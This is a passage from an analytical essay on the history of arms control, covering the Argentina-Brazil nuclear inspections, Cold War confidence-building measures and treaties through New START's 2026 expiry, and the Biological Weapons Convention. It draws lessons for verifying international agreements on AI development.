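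Money also mattered. In the 1980s both countries had heavy foreign debts and runaway inflation, and their finance ministries came to think that the nuclear programmes discouraged foreign investors. Those were good reasons to cut the programmes, but they do not by themselves explain why a government would let its neighbour's engineers inspect what remained.

The low intensity of the rivalry is probably the most important cause, and the one scholars dispute most. Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015) describes an American intelligence estimate of September 1982, which warned that if one country built a nuclear device, the other might rush to follow. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, a summary of the officials' meeting, likewise describes a dangerous competition that Sarney and Alfonsín averted by a "leap of faith". By contrast, the University of Birmingham's *Workshop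 on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), a report on the same meeting, concludes that the political rivalry never became a nuclear one.

The second reading fits the evidence better. Brazil's leaders were not very worried about Argentina, which nearly went to war with Chile in 1978 and fought Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, so Brazil was not its most pressing enemy. The CIA, despite any fears for the future, came to report that neither country had a weapons programme. Some Brazilian officers did want a bomb eventually, but their view never prevailed. The case looked like a promising example of "security dilemma sensibility", an idea that Nicholas Wheeler, who helped organise the research, had developed with Ken Booth. But Spektor found no compelling evidence that Brazil held back because it understood Argentine fears and expected restraint in return.

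Mallea and colleagues warn that the retired officials tended to make the cooperation sound smoother than it was, because both countries still use its success to resist tougher international demands. The documents show plenty of suspicion and recrimination, but little fear that the other side was close to a bomb.

A little trust was enough because a cheating neighbour would still have needed years to build a weapon. In the ordinary rivalry in the trust table, a state that holds back alone ends up two points worse off than in a mutual race. If that gap is only half a point, the trust needed for restraint drops from 67% to 33%.

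### Hidden centrifuges and a nuclear submarine

Inspection did not end the mistrust. In 2004, while starting up an industrial enrichment plant at Resende, Brazil refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It said it was protecting commercial secrets. That was plausible, because few countries can build good centrifuges, but a cheating country could have given the same reason.

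After difficult negotiations, the IAEA accepted an arrangement in which screens hid the centrifuges while inspectors checked the pipes and measured the uranium going in and coming out. Inspectors can also arrive at enrichment plants unannounced and swipe surfaces for stray particles, which show how highly a plant has enriched its uranium. ABACC has since trained its own and IAEA inspectors together at Resende. These inspection methods are good at catching diversion but less good at establishing how efficient the centrifuges are, which affects how quickly Brazil could make bomb material if it ever threw the inspectors out.

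Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine is a harder case because inspectors cannot visit a reactor on patrol, and no country without nuclear weapons has yet operated such a vessel. The agreement with the IAEA allows special procedures for naval fuel, and Brazil began discussing them with the agency in 2022. The submarine plan helped keep Brazil from seeking a bomb, although it looks like a loophole. The navy won the struggle among the three armed services over the nuclear programme, and it argued against weapons because it wanted submarines.

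Both countries have also refused the Additional Protocol, a set of stronger IAEA inspection rights that most NPT members accept. Brazil objects that countries with nuclear weapons do not face the same demands. Some Argentines want to sign, but others fear that the protocol would make ABACC redundant and end their only access to Brazil's programme, which suggests that Argentina still values that access.

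According to a leaked American cable from 2009, Argentine officials said that if Brazil left ABACC or developed the capacity to build a bomb, Argentina would demonstrate its own skill with an advanced peaceful project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker. Spektor concludes that the arrangements have managed mistrust between the two countries without removing it, so they still trust each other less than France and Germany do.

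### What AI rivals could borrow

AI rivals could take some of the early steps without giving up much. A government could privately tell its rival about a major advance before announcing it, or invite the rival's officials to a laboratory whose existence it had kept secret. Such a visit would give officials on both sides a reason to meet again, and would show whether a leader could get the country's own companies and armed forces to cooperate, though it would verify almost nothing.

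A joint secretariat with equal numbers of staff from each side could also work for AI, since neither government would have to accept inspection by a body that the other controlled. A third party could then check the secretariat's findings on behalf of other countries. The compromise at Resende may be the most useful precedent, because inspectors there confirm what a machine produces without learning how it works. However, inspectors can weigh uranium and detect its traces, while nobody has an equally reliable way to measure what a data centre produces.

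Crossed inspections would be much riskier. ABACC borrows experts from each country's nuclear industry because they know what to look for. The AI equivalent would be sending engineers from leading American companies into Chinese laboratories, and Chinese engineers into American ones. Their expertise would make them excellent inspectors, but it would also make them equally good at spotting techniques worth copying. Brazil hid its centrifuges from inspectors even though it and Argentina had few such secrets to protect.

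The two countries also shared a grievance against outsiders, which gave each a reason to help the other look trustworthy. The United States and China have no comparable reason, because each regards the other as the main problem. Two middle powers that resent depending on American and Chinese AI would resemble Argentina and Brazil more closely, but an agreement between them would do little about the most dangerous race, which is between the United States and China.

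Argentina and Brazil also had time. Fourteen years passed between Findley's trip and the Guadalajara agreement, and nearly four between the first reports about Cachimbo and the closing of the shaft. Argentine officials called their approach "strategic patience". They could wait because they did not believe that Brazil was about to test a bomb, and a single test would not have let Brazil disarm Argentina. A government that discovered a rival's secret AI project and thought the rival was months from a decisive advantage would be unlikely to wait four years for an explanation.

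## Cold War confidence-building and arms treaties, 1975 to 2026

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could not be as patient with each other as Argentina and Brazil were, because both kept large tank armies in Germany and a big exercise could hide the start of an invasion or be mistaken for one. They began with confidence-building measures, limited steps that make intentions clearer without cutting arms. Washington and Moscow already had a hotline and rules for encounters at sea. From 1975 the two alliances announced their exercises to each other, in 1986 they accepted inspections, and over the next few years they signed treaties that led them to destroy tens of thousands of weapons. None of those treaties binds both Washington and Moscow today.

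### From Helsinki to Stockholm

In August 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other European state signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included a short section on military exercises. In September 1986 the same 35 states, meeting as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), went much further in the *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

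| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of a European border | All of the European part |
| Observers | If the host chose to invite them | Two from every state, at 17,000 troops or more |
| Very large exercises | No restriction | Above 40,000 troops, only if announced by the previous November; above 75,000, a year earlier still |
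| Inspection on demand | None | Within 36 hours, up to three a year in each country |
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding |

Advance notice changed what states could infer from a gathering of troops. If every government announces its exercises six weeks ahead, an unannounced concentration of troops is a warning, whatever excuse the government responsible gives. An unlicensed uranium mine would have been a similar warning under the 1946 plan.

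Under the Stockholm rules, a government that suspected a violation named an area to inspect and gave its reasons. The other government had 24 hours to reply and could not delay the visit by disputing those reasons. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area, on the ground or from the air, with their own maps and cameras. One of them could watch the aircraft's navigation instruments, so that the host's pilots could not mislead the team about where they were. The host could close off sensitive sites, but it had to keep the closed areas as small as possible.

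Under the rules, a government did not have to give 42 days' notice of an exercise if its own troops had no advance warning, and it had to admit observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. Russia later used this exception heavily, including for a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in February 2014 as its forces moved into Crimea.

Soviet governments had long treated inspection as a form of spying, and Moscow accepted it at Stockholm only in the last weeks of the talks. The West then made concessions too. The United States agreed to give notice of troops it flew to Europe, and Western negotiators settled for a higher threshold than they wanted (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

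### Missiles, tanks and open skies

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. NATO replied in 1979 by offering talks while preparing to base American missiles in Europe. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019), and about two-thirds of these were Soviet.

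Inspectors first counted the missiles at each base, then watched crews blow them up or cut them in half. Each side could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years and monitor certain missile factories. A total ban made verification easier because finding a single missile was enough to prove a violation, whereas a ceiling would have required inspectors to count every missile.

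The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, limited the weapons that an invasion would need. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact had more weapons, so it had to cut more. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (2023) counts more than 52,000 weapons removed and some 6,000 inspections by 2008. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* notes other estimates of more than 70,000 weapons destroyed.

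The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's entire territory. By October 2019, members had made 1,500 flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). American satellites could see as much or more, but many members had no comparable satellites.

### Common security and New Thinking

These agreements followed a change in how some influential people thought about safety. The Palme Commission's 1982 report turned the idea of common security into a list of policies. It called for equal conventional forces at lower levels, a ban on nuclear tests, and a strip of central Europe free of battlefield nuclear weapons, perhaps 150 kilometres deep on each side of the border. The commission's members included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgy Arbatov, who ran the Moscow institute that studied the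 United States and Canada. Palme spoke at the opening of the Stockholm conference in January 1984.

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and adopted much of this. Soviet planners had measured safety by their ability to defeat any likely coalition. Under his "New Thinking", Gorbachev argued that the Soviet Union could not be safe while the United States felt unsafe. He also argued that the Soviet Union needed only "reasonable sufficiency", meaning enough force to defend itself but not enough for a surprise attack. In Jervis's terms, he wanted forces that others could recognise as defensive.

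In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced how such ideas reached Gorbachev. Western and Soviet scientists had met for decades at the Pugwash conferences, which physicists founded in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor nuclear tests, and that summer American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, arranged the project on the Soviet side. Before Moscow accepted inspections at the Stockholm conference, the project had shown that Soviet officials could let foreigners near a secret site without disaster.

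Scientists also helped to separate the INF Treaty from a dispute over missile defence. Gorbachev had refused to sign any agreement unless Ronald Reagan limited his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, argued at a Moscow forum in February 1987 that the Soviet Union could defeat such a system cheaply and should stop making other agreements depend on limiting it. Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles later that month. Soviet weapons scientists had given him similar advice, so it is unclear how much Sakharov's speech added.

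Evangelista thought the experts' influence depended on how each country was governed. In the Soviet Union few outsiders could reach the leader, but an idea that did reach him could quickly become policy. American experts had easier access to officials and Congress but much more trouble getting anything adopted. Sceptics reply that Gorbachev chose the experts who agreed with him. They have a point, since Arbatov was already on the Palme Commission under Leonid Brezhnev, when Soviet policy hardly changed. The networks needed a leader who was already willing, whom they could then supply with worked-out proposals and people to carry them out.

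### Unilateral steps and costly signals

Gorbachev often acted before he had an agreement. The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a method for doing this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, and it works roughly as follows:

1. A government announces that it will take a series of steps to reduce tension, and gives dates for them.
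2. It invites the rival to respond in kind but does not make the first steps depend on a response.
3. It carries out each step on schedule, in a form the rival can check.
4. It keeps enough force to retaliate, and answers any attempt to exploit it firmly but in proportion.
5. It takes larger steps if the rival reciprocates, and otherwise keeps the steps small.

Osgood expected the series of friendly gestures to wear down suspicion. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), asked why a suspicious government should trust such gestures, since an aggressive state might also make them to catch its rival off guard. Kydd argued that a gesture reassures if it requires a sacrifice so large that an aggressive state would be unlikely to make it, but not so large that a peaceful state would refuse too.

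Suppose a Western government thinks there is a 40% chance that Soviet leaders want only security. If the Soviets then make a gesture, the government's new estimate depends on how likely leaders who want only security were to make it, and how likely leaders who want more were to make it.

| Gesture | Chance that peaceful leaders make it | Chance that aggressive leaders make it | Confidence afterwards |
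|---|---|---|---|
| A speech about peace | 80% | 70% | 43% |
| A large cut in attack forces | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| The same cut, when the country can't afford the forces | 80% | 60% | 47% |

Only the second gesture lifts confidence above the 67% needed for restraint in the ordinary rivalry described earlier. Several smaller gestures can also pass that threshold together. Three gestures, each one and a half times as likely to come from peaceful leaders as from others, would raise confidence from 40% to 50%, then 60%, then 69%. This supports Osgood's idea of a series, provided that each step adds new evidence rather than repeating the last.

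The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests followed Osgood's method closely. Gorbachev announced it in advance, began it on 6 August 1985, and extended it several times although the United States kept testing. Other countries could check it with seismographs. But American officials argued that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and would lose little by pausing, which made the moratorium a weak signal in Kydd's sense. Moscow resumed testing in February 1987 without having changed American policy. The invitation to the seismologists was probably more informative than the moratorium, because it gave up some of the secrecy that the Soviet military valued.

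The Soviet Union sent a stronger signal at the Stockholm conference by accepting inspection. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, came in person in August 1986 to announce the decision. Inspections harm a government that is planning a surprise attack far more than one that is not, so accepting them was better evidence than a promise that the Soviet Union was not planning one. Akhromeyev's presence also suggested that the army would comply.

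In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years. He would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. The withdrawn units would include troops trained to cross rivers under fire, whom an invader of Western Europe would need much more than a defender would. These cuts went well beyond the small first steps Osgood had proposed, though the nuclear arsenal would still protect the country if no other state made cuts in return.

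Kydd thinks that large steps like these, along with the INF Treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, did the most to persuade the West, and that Gorbachev finished persuading it in 1989 by letting the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. The new administration of George H. W. Bush still spent months that year considering whether to believe him.

### Economic weakness and American pressure

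Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth offered a rival explanation in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). They argued that the Soviet Union had to retreat because it was losing the competition, whether or not its leaders' thinking had changed. Its growth had slowed since the 1970s, it spent a much larger share of its income on defence than the United States did, and it was cut off from the international production networks that were making Western industry more inventive. Supporters of Reagan add that his arms build-up made competing more expensive.

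The INF Treaty is the best evidence for this view. Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, when only the Soviet Union had modern ones in place, and Moscow refused. It agreed after NATO had deployed missiles of its own. Without that deployment, Moscow would have had much less reason to give up so many missiles.

But the same pressure had produced the opposite response in November 1983, when the economy was already stagnating and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks as the first American missiles arrived. Inspections did not save much money either, and a government that only wanted to save money could have cut its forces while keeping its secrets. Economic weakness explains why some retreat was likely and why Moscow accepted unequal cuts, but it does not explain well why the retreat was so open. That openness depended on Gorbachev and his advisers.

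If weakness did force the cuts, the West could also infer less from them about Soviet intentions, as the last row of the table shows. A government can have good reason to accept a bargain that its successors do not feel bound by once the country recovers. Soviet officers thought at the time that Gorbachev had conceded too much in the CFE talks, and that NATO should have cut its naval forces, where it was stronger.

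### How the treaties ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement to limit missile defences, was the first treaty to end. By then the United States was far stronger than Russia and no longer wanted the limit.

| Treaty | When on-site checks stopped | How it ended | Main reasons the departing side gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM (1972) | It had none | The United States left in June 2002 | Smaller states were acquiring missiles |
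| INF (1987) | 2001, as planned | The United States left in August 2019 | Russia had a banned missile, and China had no limits |
| Open Skies (1992) | When the two countries left | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 | Russia restricted flights; then the American exit upset the balance |
| CFE (1990) | 2007 in Russia | Russia left in November 2023, and NATO members suspended it | NATO had grown, and its members had not ratified an update |
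| New START (2010) | 2020 | It expired in February 2026 | None left; Washington wanted a treaty that included China |

The INF dispute shows how a state can use tests that a treaty permits to develop a weapon that it bans. American intelligence concluded that Russia had first tested a cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at a shorter, permitted range, and the two sets of tests together gave it a banned weapon. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could also fire cruise missiles. Inspectors might have helped to settle both complaints, but the right to inspect had ended in 2001, and Russia's offer in December 2018 to discuss mutual inspections did not lead to any.

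The CFE Treaty was designed to balance two alliances, but one of them dissolved within two years of its signing. In 1999 its members agreed on a version that set national limits and allowed new NATO members to join. NATO governments would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Russia objected that the Baltic states could host unlimited forces in the meantime, and suspended its participation in the treaty in December 2007. According to Graef, cooperation then declined in stages. Russia still reported its total holdings as a gesture of goodwill, and it attended the treaty's consultative meetings until 2015, the year after it annexed Crimea.

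Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended most of the remaining confidence-building and arms control arrangements. Russia stopped reporting its forces under the Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm rules. Sharing the locations of their forces also became dangerous for Ukraine and its supporters, because it could help Russia attack them.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while NATO openly sought his country's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for one more year if the United States did the same. According to the Los Angeles Times'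 *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), Donald Trump was noncommittal and wanted any new deal to include China, but China refused to take part because its arsenal was much smaller.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported no dialogue between them.

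Each country's own planning could still bring some restraint. The Pentagon intends to put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). The requirement to be able to destroy those forces has long driven the race in long-range weapons, so dropping it would remove one reason to build more. But the same plan gives a larger role to tactical weapons, which are meant for limited use in regional wars and were never covered by New START.

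### The statement at Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. In a short statement, which the Global Times published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The statement's other three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and limits on the International Criminal Court.

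They set no limits on weapons and no date for the dialogue. They did not mention inspections, data exchanges, a replacement for New START, Ukraine or AI. Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism among the three powers, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, but the statement does not include it.

Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and within about two years their governments had accepted inspections under the Stockholm agreement and signed the INF Treaty. Five nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. A leader can endorse it without giving anything up, so by Kydd's standard an endorsement reveals little about intentions.

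The promised dialogue matters more than the sentence, though earlier dialogues did not last. China dropped nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, in protest at arms sales to Taiwan, and Washington broke off its strategic dialogue with Moscow over Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes a hint of movement: Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it accepts limits of its own. China has probably not abandoned the demand, since Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. By Kang's figures, that cut would still leave the United States with about five times as many as China.

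### What held the treaties up

Graef argues that the European agreements rested on an expectation, shared in the 1990s, that Russia and the West would build a security order acceptable to both. When they could not agree on Russia's place in it, the limits and inspections lost much of their purpose. Neither side would then accept the reforms that might have kept the agreements relevant.

A realist such as Waltz would explain the decline of these treaties mainly by changes in power. The United States left the ABM Treaty when it no longer needed Russia's consent, and Russia accepted the CFE Treaty's terms when it was weak and left after it recovered. But the institutions slowed the decline. For three years after Russia suspended New START, both governments said they were keeping to its limits, although neither could send inspectors to check.

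Thousands of inspections did not produce the kind of habit that Hopf's theory gave reason to hope for, most likely because few people depended on them. French and German steel companies had markets and a court to defend, while the arms inspectors were a small group of specialists whom a president could send home by decree. So much depended on the leader that Gorbachev could impose openness quickly and his successors could withdraw it.

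Losing the inspections also makes trust harder to rebuild. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Reuters that without transparency and predictability, relations between nuclear states are likely to be more prone to crisis (*'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*). Inspections are most valuable when relations are bad, which is also when governments are most inclined to stop them.

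The treaties decayed partly because of how they were drafted. The original CFE Treaty had no way to admit new members, the nuclear treaties had no provision for including China, and CFE's members never adapted it to drones and long-range precision weapons. Each such change required new agreement among governments that trusted each other less every year. An AI agreement would probably face this problem sooner, because better algorithms would make any limit on compute less effective. Negotiators would do better to settle how the limits will change, and who decides, while both sides still want the agreement to work.

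Inspection skills also disappear without practice. When NATO members suspended the CFE Treaty, several said they would keep conducting inspections with willing partners outside the treaty so that their officers would retain those skills.

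## The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without inspectors

Unlike the Cold War treaties under which inspectors counted missiles and tanks, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has never had inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it, and nearly every country now belongs to it. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

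### A ban defined by purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons, but states could still make and store them. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme on 25 November 1969. His advisers thought that germs added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries could copy the work cheaply. The United States therefore gave up very little by agreeing to a treaty that stopped everyone else.

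The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. According to *Biological Weapons*, a summary by the UN disarmament centre UNRCPD, members must never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Members also must not have equipment designed to deliver germs or toxins as weapons.

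The convention bans germs based on their intended use instead of listing forbidden ones. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs. This wording has aged well because it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. But checking compliance requires judging a laboratory's purpose, which the American consultants of 1946 thought inspectors could not do.

A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or, under Article VI, complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself. Russia became the first country to use Article VI in October 2022, when it accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members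 abstained. The Council has never investigated a complaint under the convention.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

Soviet leaders expanded their weapons programme soon after signing the convention. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, which made vaccines and other medicines and hid weapons research inside its institutes. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. He estimated that the whole programme, including military and agricultural laboratories, employed about 60,000. These are one insider's estimates, and Russia's military archives remain closed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, also describes an enormous programme.

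Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American programme. They assumed the Americans had only hidden it better. The belief was convenient for people whose careers depended on the work, but the convention gave them no way to find out that it was wrong.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the compound, but some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues settled the question by visiting the city in 1992 and 1993 and mapping where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

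Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted as president in May 1992 that the military had caused it. He also acknowledged that the Soviet programme had continued after 1972 and ordered an end to it. By then Western governments had learned a good deal about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. The programme had continued under Gorbachev, even while American inspectors watched his army destroy missiles.

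In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's non-military biological sites and to work out rules for visiting military ones. Western teams went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to American and British ones, including drug company plants. The three governments could not agree on access to military laboratories, and the visits stopped. Russia's main military sites, where doubts were greatest, stayed closed. David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, recounted the failure in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

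### The protocol Washington rejected

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. Under the 2001 draft, governments would have declared the laboratories and factories most relevant to weapons work. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random and investigated suspicious sites when a member asked. Hosts could have covered equipment or restricted access to protect their secrets.

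On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft protocol even with changes. He argued that it would not catch or deter determined cheats, because a weapons laboratory can pass for a legitimate one. He also said that visits would endanger American companies' trade secrets and American work on defences against germ weapons. American officials worried, too, that the protocol would weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

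European governments and other supporters replied that nobody had promised certainty, but that regular visits would have made cheating riskier and more expensive. They pointed out that chemical companies were already subject to similar inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and that American negotiators had themselves asked for some of the limits on access that weakened the inspections.

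Six weeks later, the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory and a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. The government called this work defensive. The report showed that the United States had secrets that inspectors might have found, and why other countries might have wanted to send inspectors. Many critics blamed the American rejection of inspections on the Bush administration's general dislike of treaties. That surely played a part, but American officials had also been divided over inspections under Bill Clinton.

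### Why proof and safety conflict

The United States complained that the same inspections would be too weak to catch a cheat and too intrusive to be safe. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain how both can be true. In their model, one state inspects another that might secretly arm. Inspection has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned, for instance by attacking.

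These requirements can conflict, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a state gains 6 from a secret weapons programme if it goes undetected and loses 4 if it is caught. If *d* is the chance of detection, the expected gain from cheating is 6(1 − *d*) − 4*d*, or 6 − 10*d*, so inspections must have at least a 60% chance of detecting the programme to deter it. Now suppose the inspecting state gains 5 from keeping the agreement and could gain 10*d* by exploiting what its inspectors see. It will keep the agreement only if *d* is at most 50%, so no level of inspection meets both requirements.

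If better procedures halve what the inspectors learn about other matters, exploiting that information is worth only 5*d*, and a detection rate of 60% or more is enough. If satellites and spies can reach 60% on their own, the two states don't need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several negotiations.

| What states tried to limit | What checking required | What it might have exposed | Result |
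|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922 and 1930 | Spies and press reports | Nothing more than spies already saw | Limits without inspectors |
| Armies and air forces between the world wars | Inspectors | How weak Britain's defences were | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | Access to almost any missile site | Secrets of other weapons | No agreement |
| The same missiles, 1985–87 | Narrower inspections, with a sensor at a missile factory | Little about permitted missiles | The INF Treaty |
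| Iraq's banned weapons, 1991–2003 | Access to palaces and the security service | How to find and overthrow Saddam Hussein | No agreement |

The Iraqi case shows why refusing inspection should not be treated as proof of hidden weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Russia may also have had reasons other than hiding a weapons programme for keeping its military laboratories closed, though its record makes such a programme easier to suspect.

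Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, by making inspections more thorough until cheating was no longer worthwhile. But in the main version of their model only one state can arm, so the other loses nothing by waiting. A country that had halted its own AI research under an agreement would have further to catch up if its rival broke the agreement, even if it found out at once.

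The Biological Weapons Convention is not one of their cases. Nor is it a counterexample, even though states signed it without any means of checking compliance. A deal in their sense is one under which nobody arms, and between Washington and Moscow the convention did not meet that definition almost from the start. States were able to sign it because the West was giving up weapons it did not much want.

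### Which technologies states can control

Nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why biology is so difficult. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) measures technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on what the technology looks like, whether both uses share a production process, where states deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are likely to learn about many things the agreement doesn't cover.

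| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects | Warships and aircraft. States rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology. States accept intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons and drones. Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies this way and call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". They found only one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, and regard its lack of verification as support for their theory. Nuclear technology is just as ambiguous as biology, but an inspector in a power station learns little about a country's tanks or its other industries. This helps explain why Argentina and Brazil could let each other's engineers into their nuclear facilities.

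Chemical weapons are the hardest case for this explanation. The chemical industry is also widespread, yet the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe answer that only specialised military units handled chemical weapons, so inspections threatened trade secrets more than military ones. But they describe biological weapons in much the same way. Quantity may explain the difference better. A useful chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, much of it made from a limited set of ingredients, whereas a laboratory can grow a biological weapon from a small sample and quickly destroy the evidence. If so, American doubts in 2001 about whether inspections could detect violations were stronger than the doubts about whether they could protect secrets.

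### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well, and they are right about most military uses. Outsiders cannot tell what a data centre is for by looking at it, and an army can run a civilian model on classified computers that outsiders never see. The army can often adapt the model to military work just by changing its instructions.

AI also scores high on the second scale, since copying a trained model costs almost nothing and the same system can be useful in intelligence, logistics, weapons and ordinary business. Military AI is also harder to inspect without exposing other secrets than germ weapons were. Germ weapons were confined to a few specialised laboratories, but an inspector who examined an army's AI might learn how the whole army worked. A treaty that permitted AI "for peaceful purposes" and banned the rest would therefore probably end up without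 inspectors, as the 1972 convention did.

AI's place on these scales changes if states limit something other than military use. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers between the world wars could have verified a ban on all motor vehicles much more easily than a ban on military ones, but the broader ban would have hurt their economies too much. A limit on the largest AI training runs, whoever carries them out, would also be easier to verify than a limit on military use, and it would do less economic harm because people could go on using existing models. As with uranium mines under the 1946 plan, inspectors would not have to judge the owner's purpose. That would move AI up the first scale, close to warships. AI would still score high on the second, so the limit would depend on technical ways to check compute without exposing secrets.

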